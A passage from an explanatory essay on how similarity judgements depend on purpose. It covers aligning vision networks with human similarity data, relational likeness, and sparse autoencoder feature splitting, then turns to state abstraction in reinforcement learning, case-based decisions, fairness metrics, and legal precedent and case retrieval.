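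After this training, all the students agreed with the majority on coarse triplets more often than a typical person did. Agreement on fine triplets improved less, and DINOv1's did not improve at all. The students also became unsure about the triplets that people found hard. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

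The students also matched older human data better. On Peterson's ratings of assorted objects, the correlation for ViT-B rose from 0.09 to 0.70. On his ratings within single categories, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.45, and the improvement came from animals and cars. The training made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables, which Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect are less common in THINGS.

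In the original ViT-B, the vectors for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, the lizard vectors were closer to those for other animals.

### How much the human judgements contributed

The students could have improved just because their teacher was strong, even if it had not been adjusted to human judgements. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure with an unadjusted teacher. They also adjusted each network directly with its own W and b, without a teacher. The table shows the accuracy of three networks on coarse triplets.

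| | Original | Unadjusted teacher | Own W and b | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36% | 56% | 41% | 68% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 66% | 69% |
| SigLIP | 47% | 52% | 68% | 68% |

For ViT-B, the unadjusted teacher accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain. For DINOv2, it worsens the result, so that network's entire gain depends on the human data.

SigLIP nearly reached its final score using just its own W and b, which can only stretch, rotate, mix and shift the coordinates. Its vectors must already have contained the information about broad categories, but with too little weight on it. ViT-B's faults looked similar, but the same adjustment barely helped it, which suggests that its training on labels had removed much of that information or left it in a form that a linear adjustment can't use.

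### When the context changes the answer

Even after this training, a student network gives each photograph a fixed vector, while people's judgements shift with the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A network without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. People who see the three images next to a picture of a deer pick the canoe.

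The researchers let the context picture c determine how much each direction in the vectors counts:

similarity of i and j, given c = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of two pictures, and A_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context picture. In a toy version with one coordinate for animals and one for vehicles, the horse and cart is (1, 1), the dog is (1, 0) and the canoe is (0, 1.2). With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 1 to the dog and 1.2 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight on animals, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 2, and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

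The context-sensitive model predicted human choices up to 15% better than one without context. It also improved predictions from networks already aligned using AligNet, so fitting a network to people's average judgements doesn't make it respond to context as people do.

The human data for this test were indirect. People saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like the central one. Born and colleagues combined those two with one of the rejected pictures and treated the rejected picture as the odd one out. But someone could choose a dog and a canoe as most like a horse and cart, one for the animal and one for the vehicle, without thinking the dog and the canoe are alike.

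### Coarse distinctions come first

The weakness on coarse triplets is surprising, because networks tend to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain why this happens in networks made only of linear layers. A network that learns the properties of a set of objects learns several distinctions among them separately. Each distinction has a strength s, which is greater the more objects and properties it accounts for. If a is how much of it the network has learned so far, then in suitable units of time:

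da/dt = 2a(s − a)

In an example with a husky, a poodle, a lorry and a bus, the two animals share one property, the two vehicles share another, and each of the four also has a property of its own. The coarse distinction, between animals and vehicles, has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The fine distinction, between the husky and the poodle, has a strength of 1. If both start at a = 0.01, the network has learned half of the coarse distinction at time 1.49, but only 16% of the fine one. It has learned half of the fine distinction at time 2.30.

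The coarse distinction is stronger here because the animals share a property that the network has to output. An image classifier usually has no such shared output. If each of the four objects has only its own label, all the distinctions among them have a strength of 1, so the coarse one is no longer stronger than the others. Photographs of animals tend to look alike, so a classifier may still separate animals from vehicles early in training. If training then pushes the class averages towards equal angles from one another, the early distinction will have little effect on the final distances.

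A network's first coarse distinctions may also differ from people's. Dogs and fish are both animals but look very different, whereas a green lizard on a leaf has the same colour and background as a plant. A network could learn "green and leafy" before "animal" and still be learning coarse distinctions before fine ones.

Muttenthaler and colleagues offer the related explanation that common training objectives mostly reward networks for telling close alternatives apart. They expect similar gaps in language models, because training rewards these models for choosing among likely next words more than for representing how those words relate to unlikely ones.

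### Likeness between relations

People sometimes see two pictures as alike because the parts of each are related in the same way, and coarser categories can't account for this kind of likeness. A row of matches at successive stages of burning resembles a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening, because both show something changing over time. Matches and bananas belong together only in a category as broad as "physical objects", which would include every other object too.

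The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed the distinction between shared attributes and shared relations in her work on analogy. According to research cited in *Aligned Machine* (2026), people give matching relations priority over surface features when they compare things.

To train a network on this kind of likeness, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (*Relational Visual Similarity*, 2025) needed captions that described a picture's logic without naming its objects. They started with LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images, and trained a model to select pictures with a pattern that other pictures could share. The model kept about seven in every thousand. Separately, people assembled 532 groups of two to ten pictures that shared a pattern, because a pattern is much easier to describe from several examples than from one. An AI model wrote one caption for each group, such as "transformation of {subject}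 over time", and people checked the captions.

The researchers trained a captioning model on these groups and applied it to the selected pictures, producing 114,881 captioned pictures. They then trained a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to give each picture a vector close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. The pictures of the burning matches and the ripening bananas get similar vectors because their captions are nearly the same.

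For the test, they searched a collection of about 28,000 pictures for the nearest neighbour of each of 1,000 query pictures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored from 0 to 10 how well each result matched the query's logic.

| Measure of similarity | Average score |
|---|---|
| LPIPS, trained to match people's judgements of small visual differences | 4.56 |
| DINO, trained on images without labels | 5.14 |
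| CLIP, trained on images paired with text | 5.91 |
| The new model | 6.77 |

Further training on the new captions also improved DINO and CLIP, but not to the level of the new model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that recognising relational likeness requires knowledge of the world, which a model can get from language. Recognising that a burning match and a ripening banana are both changing does seem to require knowing what happens to matches and bananas. But the new model is also a different and much larger network than the older ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its knowledge of language.

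The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a randomly chosen picture would score. LPIPS compares low-level appearance, yet it scored 4.56 on a scale where 0 means no shared logic. Pictures that look alike may often share a pattern too, or GPT-4o may have given credit for appearance despite instructions not to.

People also compared the new model's results with each rival's, giving about 900 answers per rival. They preferred the new model's picture 42.5% to 60.7% of the time, depending on the rival. The other answers were ties or votes for the rival. These results support the ranking more than they support GPT-4o's individual scores.

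The captions don't fully separate relations from attributes. One describes a black-and-white picture with a single object in bright colour, which is largely a matter of appearance. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their 532 groups may be biased and that one picture can contain several relations. The picture of the matches shows change over time but also a row of identical objects, and a user would have to specify which of these the search should look for.

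### Features that split

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of a network's vectors using only a few features, so it seems suited to finding the network's own level of abstraction. But the researcher chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of features available, and that choice affects how finely the features divide the cases.

A sparse autoencoder usually learns by reducing both its reconstruction error and the total strength of the features it uses. Suppose a network represents a husky as (1, 0.5) and a poodle as (1, −0.5). If the autoencoder has room for only one dog feature, the best direction for it is (1, 0). Both dogs then have that feature at a strength of 1, so the autoencoder loses the difference between them.

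A larger dictionary can learn a separate direction for each breed. Each dog then needs only one feature, with a strength of 1.12, and the error is zero. Keeping the general dog feature and adding breed features would take a total strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the training objective favours a separate feature for each breed. The husky and the poodle shared their only feature in the small dictionary but share none in the large one, although the network's own vectors haven't changed.

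In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With a larger dictionary of features, they found three, including one mainly for the digits and one mainly for the letters. They call this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

The new husky and poodle directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so a researcher can still group them together after the split. Splitting therefore doesn't make the levels arbitrary. The network's vectors can support both levels, but a list of features from one dictionary shows only one.

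Agreement with people also depends on the layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that agreement peaked in the last layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images paired with text.

### Can people be wrong about likeness?

A network can agree with people about which things are alike and still be wrong. If people were asked to pick the odd one out of a dolphin, a shark and a cow, many would probably pick the cow, because the other two have fins and live in the sea. But dolphins and cows are both mammals, so grouping them together is more useful for predicting which animals breathe air or suckle their young. A network trained to match the majority would learn the grouping that is less useful for those predictions.

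Muttenthaler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may vary between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable. People also often disagreed about the coarse triplets, on which a typical person matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time. On many of these triplets, the majority answer may reflect which point of likeness happened to occur to more people.

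One of their own checks illustrates why it matters which features people are asked to compare. They selected the 200 pairs of photographs on which the students of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers differed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair was. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the adjusted teacher's student and at −0.12 with those in the other student. But the instructions told people to compare the content and ignore superficial visual features. The result might have been different if they had been told to compare colour and style.

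Tests scored against something other than similarity judgements are more informative. In BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks, a classifier learns a category from some of its kinds and is tested on others. For example, it might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles. This comes close to testing for the features that unite a category, because features peculiar to the training breeds no longer help. AligNet improved every network on all four benchmarks. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

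In 32 of 40 comparisons, networks also became better at learning a category from a single labelled photograph. Most of the improvement came from the teacher and the training method, since students of the unadjusted teacher improved nearly as much. The human judgements added a small but consistent benefit.

These results are good reason to think that people's sense of similarity contains information about which features generalise, at least for familiar objects. People have spent their lives predicting how animals, food and tools behave, so their groupings have had to work in many circumstances. This argument gives little support to judgements of tissue slides by people who have had no practice with them.

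Agreement between people and language models also doesn't independently confirm that their groupings are correct. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 answered odd-one-out questions about 1,854 objects. The vectors fitted to the models' answers closely resembled those fitted to people's, with recognisable dimensions such as "animal-related". But these models learned from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up a mistaken human grouping as easily as a correct one.

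## When does a similarity judgement help a decision?

A doctor who looks up similar past patients usually wants to know what to do for her current patient. Grouping patients together loses nothing for that purpose if the same action is best for all of them, even if they differ in every other way. For example, someone deciding whether to call a dog over can treat all huskies alike, whatever they are standing on.

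To put this exactly, let u(x, a) be how well action a turns out for case x. The condition is that each group has an action a* for which:

u(x, a*) ≥ u(x, a), for every case x in the group and every action a

A person who knows only which group a case belongs to can then do as well as someone who knows every detail of it. She still needs enough past cases in the group to find out which action a* is.

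### Two drugs for one disease

Suppose that disease A has two equally common subtypes, A1 and A2, and that doctors can treat it with drug X or drug Y.

| | A1 | A2 | All patients with disease A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured by drug X | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cured by drug Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A doctor who compares her patient with everyone who has had disease A can't choose between drugs X and Y, since each cures half of those patients. If she compares the patient only with others of the same subtype, she will give X for A1 and Y for A2, and cure 65% of her patients on average. Disease A as a whole doesn't meet the condition because no single drug is best for both subtypes.

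Matching on more details doesn't necessarily help. If she also requires the same age, weight and blood pressure, she may find only two past patients who took X. If both had A1, there is a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) that X failed at least once, in which case X would look no better than Y.

Say she finds two exact matches for each drug, picks the drug that cured more of them, and tosses a coin if they tie. She will pick the better drug 72.5% of the time and cure about 57% of her patients. That is better than the 50% she gets from using the disease alone, but worse than the 65% she gets from using the subtype, because two patients per drug are too few, even when they match exactly.

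The best level of abstraction therefore depends partly on how much data there is. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh propose choosing the level with statistical tests, and prove a guarantee that holds for limited data under certain assumptions. In the example, such a test could check whether X's cure rates for two groups of patients differ by more than chance would explain.

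Whether a similarity judgement helps also depends on the decision. If everyone with disease A is contagious, a doctor deciding whether to isolate a patient needs to know only the disease, and splitting the records by subtype would leave her with less evidence for no benefit. If patients with subtype A1 stay contagious for three days and those with A2 for ten, she still needs only the disease to decide whether to isolate a patient, but she needs the subtype to decide for how long.

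The useful groups don't have to follow the usual classification of diseases. If patients with another disease also do best on X, they belong with the A1 patients when a doctor is choosing a drug, though perhaps for no other purpose.

### When one decision leads to another

Treatment often takes several steps, and each step affects which choices come next. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the value of an action is the total reward a decision-maker can expect after taking it.

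*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five conditions for treating two states as the same. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the results. The table covers planning, where a program already knows the probabilities and rewards, and Q-learning, where it estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

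| What the states must share | Does planning find a best policy? | Does Q-learning find one? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and chance of reaching each group of states, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action, whatever policy follows | Yes | Yes |
| Value of every action, if the best policy follows | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
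| Best action | Not always | Not always |

Sharing a best action was enough for the single choice between two drugs, but it isn't always enough for a sequence of choices. Suppose a patient can have surgery or wait, and the chance of recovery is 90% after surgery and 40% after waiting. Either way, the best next step is rest, so a program that groups states by their best action will merge the two conditions into one state, "should rest", and assign it a single chance of recovery, such as 65%. Surgery and waiting will then appear to give the same chance of recovery, and the program will recommend waiting because surgery is painful and expensive.

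The merged state is fine for deciding what to do after surgery, but it leaves out the reason for having surgery. If the program merges conditions only when their best actions also have the same value, it keeps these two separate.

In an example from Walsh and his co-authors, a character moves around a grid. The state includes the character's position, a colour and a counter. Two of the four actions change the colour or the counter, which loses points and doesn't help. The number of points lost by changing the colour depends on the current colour, so a program has to keep track of the colour to compute the value of every action. It can ignore both the colour and the counter if it only has to compute the best action and its value.

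With 100 colours and 100 counter settings, each position has 10,000 combinations. Ignoring the counter leaves 100, and ignoring the colour too leaves one. But a program that groups states only by their best action also ignores the vertical position, and Walsh and colleagues found that it then plans badly.

Checking whether a grouping preserves the best actions is circular, because it requires already knowing them. Jong and Stone point out that discovering such structure is harder than learning what to do. They use easy problems to discover which features don't matter, then ignore those features on hard ones. Walsh and colleagues extend this approach to all five conditions. Their method solves several related problems and keeps every feature that at least one of them needed. If it has solved only a few problems, or the new one is unusual, it may drop a feature that the new problem needs. A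 network that ignores background because it never mattered in training carries the same risk.

These conditions assume the goal is to find a good policy. Hospitals sometimes want instead to use records of patients treated under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would work. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) proposes separate conditions for that purpose.

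### Measuring distance by consequences

Few situations match exactly, so it helps to have a measure of how nearly two states are the same. One such measure comes from bisimulation, the strictest condition in the table, which requires the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each group. The bisimulation distance between states s and t is:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

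R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because W measures that distance using d itself, a program starts with every d at 0 and recalculates until the values stop changing.

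Suppose a walker meets an animal and can either call it or ignore it, after which the walk ends. Calling a husky earns 1 point, calling a wolf loses 1, and ignoring either earns 0. The distance between a husky on snow and a husky on grass is 0, and the distance between a husky and a wolf is 2, whatever they are standing on. If two paths look identical but one leads to a husky and the other to a wolf, then with γ = 0.9 the distance between the paths is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because they lead to different animals.

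The values of two states differ by at most their bisimulation distance, so it is safe to treat nearby states alike. Distant states may also be safe to treat alike, because the distance counts actions that a sensible agent would never take. The two paths, for example, differ in value by only 0.9 because the walker can ignore the wolf.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained a network so that the distance between the vectors of two camera images approximated their bisimulation distance. They tested it on simulated robots with unrelated videos playing in the background. The videos didn't affect the robots' rewards, so they added nothing to the distance the network was learning. The method generally did better than the alternatives they tested, including ones that train a network to reconstruct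 the whole image.

This method directly makes neighbours depend on what matters for a task, but it is only as good as the rewards it uses. If a robot has never earned a reward, every term in the formula is 0, so the formula doesn't train the network to separate any two images. Changing the task changes the rewards, so images that were close together may no longer be.

### Deciding from remembered cases

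Bisimulation requires estimates of what every action leads to. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory for people who have only memories of past cases, in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). A person facing a new problem p scores each action a by adding up its past results, weighted by similarity:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

The sum covers every remembered case in which the person took action a in problem q and got result r. The function s measures how similar the two problems are, and u measures how good the result was.

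Suppose that a doctor remembers 10 patients of each subtype for each drug, with the same cure rates as before. She counts a cure as 1 and a failure as 0. For a new patient with A1, she gives past A1 patients a similarity of 1 and past A2 patients a similarity of s. Then:

U(X) = 8 + 2s and U(Y) = 5 + 5s

X has the higher score whenever s is less than 1, so the doctor picks the right drug even if she thinks the subtypes are nearly the same. If s is 1, both drugs score 10. A search engine that ranked patients by the look of each hospital's slides, rather than by subtype, would also give the two drugs nearly equal scores.

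Adding up results also favours whatever doctors have done most often. If she remembers 20 patients of each subtype who took Y, Y's score rises to 10 + 10s, and Y beats X for the A1 patient even though Y is the worse drug. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider a version that uses averages instead of totals, which avoids this problem.

In their theory, the similarity function comes from the person's own choices. They show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions acts as if weighting past cases in this way. The theory therefore describes how people use similarity, and a person can fit it while using a bad measure of similarity.

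### Treating similar people similarly

Sometimes the question is whether a set of decisions is fair, as when a bank decides who gets a loan. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that similar people should receive similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. If two applicants are 0.1 apart under d and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

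The rule depends almost entirely on d. If d is 0 for every pair of applicants, the bank must give them all the same chance, including those who can't repay. If d is 1 for every pair, the rule doesn't restrict the bank at all. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable measure is the hard part. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might provide one, and that the measure should be open to public debate.

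If the bank took its distances from a network trained to predict which loans past managers approved, the network might place people from two neighbourhoods far apart because those managers treated them differently. The rule would then allow the bank to keep treating them differently. As with the drugs, the measure also has to fit the decision. Patients with A1 and A2 are far apart when a doctor is choosing a drug, but they may be at a distance of 0 when a hospital decides who gets the next appointment.

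### How broadly to read a precedent

The demand to treat like cases alike is much older in law, where courts use past decisions, or precedents, to decide new cases. *Understanding Similarity* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) illustrates the difficulty with the British case of Donoghue v Stevenson. Mrs Donoghue drank ginger beer from an opaque bottle, then found a decomposing snail in it. She fell ill and sued the manufacturer, and the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who consume its products.

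Which later cases resemble hers depends on how one describes it:

| Description of the precedent | A worm in a bottle of lemonade | Broken glass in a tin of fruit | A car with a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A snail in an opaque bottle of drink | No | No | No |
| A decomposing animal in a drink | Yes | No | No |
| A harmful object in food or drink | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dangerous fault that the buyer couldn't have found | Yes | Yes | Yes |

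Every description is true of the original case. Choosing between them means deciding the *ratio decidendi*, lawyers' term for the reason on which the case rests. Hahn and Chater argue that a court making this choice is deciding what the law is as well as judging similarity.

They therefore divide legal reasoning from cases into two stages. Similarity helps a lawyer find the precedents that might apply. The court then decides between them by considering the purposes of the law and the consequences of each reading. Its ruling then determines whether the new case counts as similar.

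Law is harder than the drug example because a court's decision partly determines which outcome is right. A doctor can check whether she has grouped her patients well by using a clinical trial to see whether X cures more A1 patients than Y, but a court has no comparable test.

Some legal theorists, including the American judge Richard Posner, think that similarity does not really help courts make such decisions. In 1914, a California court held the owner of a lift to the same strict standard of care as a railway. A commentator explained that both have passengers' lives in their control. A sceptic would reply that this is a principle, which the court could have applied without comparing lifts and trains. The objection is convincing as an account of how a court should justify its decision, but a lawyer still has to find the railway cases first. Research on reasoning also suggests that people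 often reason directly from one case to another without consciously retrieving a principle.

Matching every feature of a precedent may not be enough to decide a new case. Hahn and Chater describe a murderer who met all the conditions for inheriting from his victim, but the court refused to let him benefit from his crime. GREBE, an early program for legal reasoning, discarded any features of a new case that the precedent lacked. A program like that would ignore the murder if no earlier inheritance case had included one.

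### Relevant and sufficient similarity

Moniz Lopes (2024), in *Touching the core or scratching the surface?*, distinguishes two judgements that the word "similar" can express. Two cases are relevantly similar if they share a property that matters by some standard, such as a law. They are sufficiently similar if they are alike enough to get the same outcome.

He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Angus, a black Scottish terrier, causes havoc in a restaurant. The owner bans dogs rather than black things because she thinks Angus caused the trouble by being a dog. A well-trained guide dog is relevantly similar to Angus on this view, but a court might well decide that it isn't similar enough for the ban to apply.

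Programs that search past cases usually need a numerical threshold for how similar a case must be to count. Moniz Lopes quotes a researcher who asks why an 80% match should be enough and says that an engineer and a legal expert have to set such thresholds by hand. Moniz Lopes suggests grouping cases finely enough to be informative and coarsely enough to save effort, but doesn't work out how a program would find that compromise.

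A general compromise of this kind is unlikely to suit every decision, because one small difference can change the outcome. Feng, Li and Ng (2024), in *Legal Case Retrieval*, give the example of two people who steal antibiotics from a pharmacy, one taking $908 worth and the other $998 worth. Descriptions of the two thefts would be almost identical, but California law treats a theft above a certain value as grand theft, and that value lies between the two amounts. The $998 theft therefore belongs with a $5,000 theft for choosing the charge, even though those amounts are much further apart.

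In another of their examples, the defendant in each of two cases steals medicine from someone they dislike, and the victim dies without it. One thief surrenders and the other flees abroad. Feng and colleagues count the cases as dissimilar, which makes sense if the question is how severe the sentence should be. But the cases seem similar enough for one to help decide the other if the question is whether stealing someone's medicine can amount to killing them.

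The right grouping can also change when the facts stay the same. Canada abolished the death penalty in 1976, so a murder case from before then may be a poor guide to the sentence in an otherwise identical case today. A network that computes its vectors from the facts alone would still group the two cases together.

### Similar texts and cited cases

In *Similarity and Relevance of Court Decisions*, Moodley, Hernández Serrano and colleagues (2019) tested how much of what lawyers consider relevant a program can find by comparing texts. They collected 13,828 decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union and sampled from three areas: data protection, social policy and public health. For each sampled decision, they used nine methods to find the 20 most similar texts, then checked how many of the decisions linked to it by citation were among those 20.

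The best method, which compared decisions by the short sequences of text they shared, found up to 40% of the cited cases. Methods that represent the meaning of words as vectors found only about a third as many, and vectors trained on legal documents did no better than vectors trained on news. These results may reflect the design of the test more than how well each method captures meaning. Judges often repeat standard wording from the decisions they cite, and the texts presumably also contained the citations, so matching sequences could find a cited case without capturing why it was relevant.

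All the methods did poorly when a decision cited a case from another area of law. Moodley and colleagues give the example of two cases on the free movement of goods, one about wine and the other about electrical appliances. The texts share little vocabulary, but the same rules on transporting goods may apply to both, so the cases can be similar at the level of trade law even though they concern different products.

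Citations are an imperfect standard too. A judge may overlook a relevant case or cite one for reasons other than its facts. Among decisions with similar texts, the ones judges cited tended to have many other citations. Feng and colleagues point to evidence that judges are more likely to cite judges from their own political party and judges who often cite them. A network trained to predict citations could learn these habits along with the law.

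The survey by Feng and colleagues covers newer systems that compare cases paragraph by paragraph, train on legal documents or add the text of the relevant statutes. Adding the statutes makes sense for cases like the two thefts, because the statute defines the difference between the charges and the facts alone don't show it. In a 2023 competition that used Canadian federal cases, the best system found 41% of the cited cases, and 24% of the cases it returned were correct. That is far better than chance, since each search had about four correct answers among more than 3,600 candidates. On a Chinese collection where a system only has to pick which of two cases is closer to a third, the best score was about 74%.

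These scores date from before August 2024, so they probably understate what current language models can do. Some may also be too high. Feng and colleagues note that some researchers gave their systems the whole text of the new case, including the court's reasoning and verdict, although a lawyer preparing for trial has only the facts.

### Letting doctors choose the respect

Where no single measure suits every decision, a search tool can let its user adjust the measure. Cai and colleagues (2019) built one for pathologists, which they describe in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. A pathologist gives it an image of tissue, and it finds images with similar vectors from past patients. She can then refine the search in three ways:

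- She can select the part of the image that matters, so that the tool compares only that region.
- She can mark some of the results as good examples and ask for more like them.
- She can ask for more or less of a medical feature, such as glands that have fused together.

Suppose she suspects cancer but isn't sure how advanced it is. She might compare the tissue with a wide range of tumours and benign growths to find out whether it is cancerous. To judge how advanced the cancer is, she needs to compare it with tumours at different stages and give the shape of the glands more weight than the other features. She can change the comparison during the search, whereas an engineer who fixed the similarity measure in advance would have had to guess which question she would ask.

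In tests with pathologists, Cai and colleagues found that these controls made the results more useful for diagnosis and increased the doctors' trust in the tool. Diagnostic accuracy didn't fall, but they didn't show that it rose, so the main evidence for the controls is how useful doctors found the images. Some pathologists also used the controls to investigate the tool itself, changing one feature at a time to see how the results changed. This helped them tell the tool's mistakes from their own.

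The controls depend on the doctor knowing what to ask for. She can ask for glands of a certain shape because she knows the shape matters. If the scanner is influencing the results, she may not notice, so she may not think to ask the tool to ignore it.
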